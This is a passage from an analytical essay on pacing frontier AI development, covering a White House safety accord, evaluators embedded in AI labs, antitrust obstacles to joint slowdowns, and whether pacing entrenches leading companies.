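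In September Amodei himself called for pacing, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. This show of agreement was broader and more public than the one in January, when Hassabis and Amodei talked about what they would do if everyone else paused. It included the heads of four leading American developers, most of the group that an American agreement would need to cover.

But backing Amodei's call for pacing did not commit the leaders to a maximum speed, a date for slowing down or a way to catch cheating. A chief executive could support pacing in general and still reject every specific plan as too strict or too favourable to a rival. The public statements may have raised each company's confidence that the others would cooperate, but in the launch example with a 90 percent share, that confidence alone is never enough to make a company cooperate.

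### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes four layers of controls and audits that each company is to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
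2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

Each layer is meant to catch mistakes in the others. Suppose a company's automatic controls miss a model's ability to help design a chemical weapon. The internal team might notice that the controls never tested for it. If the team is under pressure to meet a launch date and says nothing, an outside auditor may still raise the matter, and the board committee can ask the chief executive to explain. Large companies check their accounts in a similar way, but there the law requires the audit, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and executives who falsify the accounts can go to prison.

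The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results. The signatories say they are "committed to doing this" and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord was described as "morally binding". A company that breaks its word therefore risks its reputation, and perhaps its standing with the White House, only if the breach is discovered.

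The accord also has no provision on how fast the companies develop AI, so they could follow all four steps fully without slowing down. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from speed as before.

Some of this reflects what the government wanted. The White House announced the accord together with an executive order, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Less than two weeks earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued several of the companies over their support for a slowdown, which probably made the companies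 more reluctant to commit to a speed limit in writing.

The accord may still make AI safer. A lab that hadn't planned to hire an outside auditor may now do so, and the auditor may find a fault in time to fix it. Audits could also help companies trust each other. In the launch example with a 75 percent share, a company will wait if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will wait too, and a credible audit of the rival could raise its confidence to that level. But this works only if the company learns what the auditor found. Since audit results can stay private, companies may have to reassure each other mainly at the regular meetings, where most of the people speaking would have an interest in sounding careful.

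The accord's membership is another weakness. Apart from Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips, it covers five of the labs that compete to build leading models, all of them American. Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind Kimi K3, isn't a member. Its absence matters little for the four layers, which cost a lab some money but don't necessarily slow it down. It would matter much more if the signatories later added a limit on speed.

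*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes an agreement about internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures can improve a company's launch decision without changing what it gains by launching first.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Two of the signatories soon let outsiders see much more. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Its staff can publish reports that Anthropic cannot veto, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. The company's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

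OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

These arrangements allow better checking than the accord does, because an evaluator working inside a lab can see models before release and observe how the company behaves near a deadline. Outside testers often get only a short time with a nearly finished model, as METR did with OpenAI's o3. An insider might learn that the company had dropped half its planned tests, which a tester who saw only the model would probably miss.

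Fudenberg and Koh suggest that early reports about unreleased models could also make cheating on a pacing agreement less tempting. This would only work if evaluators can publish promptly. If an evaluator reports in January that a lab is keeping to an agreed pace, its rivals can rely on that in February. If the lab gets the report delayed until after its next launch, rivals see it too late to be reassured. A redaction could have a similar effect if it removed the one figure that shows how capable the new model is. Labs will often have a good commercial reason to keep that figure secret.

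Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can tell the public that a launch looks unsafe, but it can't stop the launch. Any consequences for the lab depend on how customers, governments and employees react to the report. No agreement currently limits how fast labs develop AI, so the evaluators' reports can reveal a race but can't show that a lab has broken an agreement by racing.

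### When a joint delay looks like collusion

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree not to compete, which is an obstacle for AI companies that want to agree to slow down. Suppose two chatbot companies each have an upgrade ready and agree to hold it back for six months. If 10 million subscribers would each have valued the upgrade at $5 a month, those subscribers lose $300 million in value. Customers can't tell from the delay whether the companies are testing for dangerous behaviour or avoiding the expense of competing.

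Car makers have given regulators good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, because they have twice agreed to hold back pollution controls, leaving the public with dirtier air. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case by agreeing not to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the scheme.

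An agreement to delay a dangerous AI system would have the opposite purpose, but a good purpose isn't necessarily a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional body's rule that banned engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because the test under antitrust law is whether an agreement harms competition, not whether competition in that industry is good for the public. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

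American law is more lenient toward some forms of cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits instead of condemning the agreement outright. A joint project to develop better safety tests could qualify. But the Act's protection for joint ventures generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research, so it might not cover a promise by each lab to slow its own capability work.

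*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. In the paper's model, labs that slow their research have more computing power left to serve customers, who get more service from the current generation of AI models but wait longer for the next. Because the model contains no prices, Gan does not claim that this leaves customers better off. He also does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A law firm he cites says that even the accord's regular meetings on standards, which deal with safety controls and not speed, may raise antitrust concerns.

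On 18 September 2026, before the companies had signed anything, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The allegation faces difficulties. Competitors who act alike haven't broken the law if each decided independently, and the Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour isn't enough by itself to establish an agreement. American law also generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The subscribers would have a stronger case if they could show that the leaders had privately agreed on a plan. They would also need to show that a slowdown had harmed them, which is difficult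 if the labs kept releasing new models at the same rate.

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Winning plaintiffs in private antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so an agreement that cost subscribers $300 million could cost the companies $900 million. A company could therefore face a much bigger penalty for promising to wait than the $30 million penalty it needed to face to keep that promise in the example at the start of this section.

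Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. They may have been referring to different kinds of cooperation. Companies can already share test methods or warnings about attackers with little legal risk, but jointly deciding when to train or release a model carries much more.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators can use guidance to distinguish a shared test for biological risks from an agreement on launch dates, and they can revise it as they learn. An overly broad exemption could shelter ordinary collusion for years.

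However, guidance mainly covers what the government will do. If the Justice Department wrote that it didn't intend to challenge an agreement, subscribers could still sue. Companies that fear private lawsuits would need Congress to protect them, or to set the speed limit itself. If a law required a waiting period, as in Amodei's November outline, companies could obey it without making any agreement with each other.

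### Does pacing protect the companies that are ahead?

Some critics think the leading labs want exactly this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes these critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company that already has millions of customers may be happy for everyone to stop releasing better models, since a better model is the most obvious way for a newcomer to take those customers.

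User data make the objection stronger. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth 5 more to customers because of what it has learned from them. A newcomer could overcome this with a general model worth 6 more than the incumbent's. If a pacing rule bars anyone from releasing a model worth over 3 more, the newcomer can't win, and the incumbent keeps all its users and goes on learning from them. Rivals caught up with GPT-4 largely by building better models, so a limit on capability would restrict the method that has worked best against a data lead.

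A slowdown could speed up the data loop. In Gan's main example, labs use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers when racing and about 95 percent under the common rule. The model doesn't include user data. But if the labs used the extra capacity to offer longer chats or more generous free plans, they would also collect more conversations, and the lab with the most users would probably collect the most.

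Defenders of pacing can reply that a limit on the most capable models mainly constrains the leaders. A newcomer whose model is well below the limit can go at full speed until it gets there. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, too, the follower races while the leader waits for the follower or safety research to catch up. Leads in capability therefore shrink. The incumbent's extra data may also improve its product less and less, especially if the product is already good at what most customers want.

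In the launch example, both companies earn more if both wait, so any agreement that solves their problem will make them richer. A cartel would make them richer too, so critics need to show more than that the leading companies would profit from a slowdown. The two kinds of agreement differ in their effect on everyone else, including the customers who wait longer, the people who avoid harm and the newcomers who want to compete.

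Pacing is more likely to entrench the leaders if it comes with fixed costs that small companies can't afford, or if the leaders write the standards in their own meetings. It is less likely to entrench them if the limits apply only above a certain capability and newcomers can get access to some of what the leaders learn from users. A government could make such access a condition of an antitrust waiver. The leaders would get permission to slow down together only if they gave up part of the advantage that a slowdown would protect. However, this would also create more serious competitors, which could make the race more dangerous.

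### Launch dates and user data

An agreement could reduce the pressure to launch early by setting conditions for release or by limiting what a company gains from its users' data. Several of the existing arrangements contain conditions that could delay a model, but the company concerned decides whether they apply:

| Arrangement | What could delay a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | A safer project is close to building AGI | OpenAI |
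| Seoul commitments | The company can't bring a severe risk below its own limit | Each company |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Safeguards for a dangerous capability aren't ready | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Anthropic is leading and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic |
| White House accord | No stated condition | n/a |
| Embedded evaluators | No stated condition, but a critical report could make a launch embarrassing | n/a |

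A company that has just spent a year and a large sum on a new model is poorly placed to judge whether to withhold it. Even an honest company may give itself the benefit of the doubt, particularly if a competitor has announced a launch for the following week.

None of these arrangements limits how companies train on their users' conversations or requires the leader to share those conversations with rivals. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings, which covers a small part of what companies learn from people using their models. Companies therefore still gain as much from the data loop by launching early as they did before.

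Under an agreement that covered only testing, a company could also give millions of users a model that hadn't passed its tests and call it a "limited trial." To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit how many users a model can have before it passes, and give someone outside the company the right to count them.
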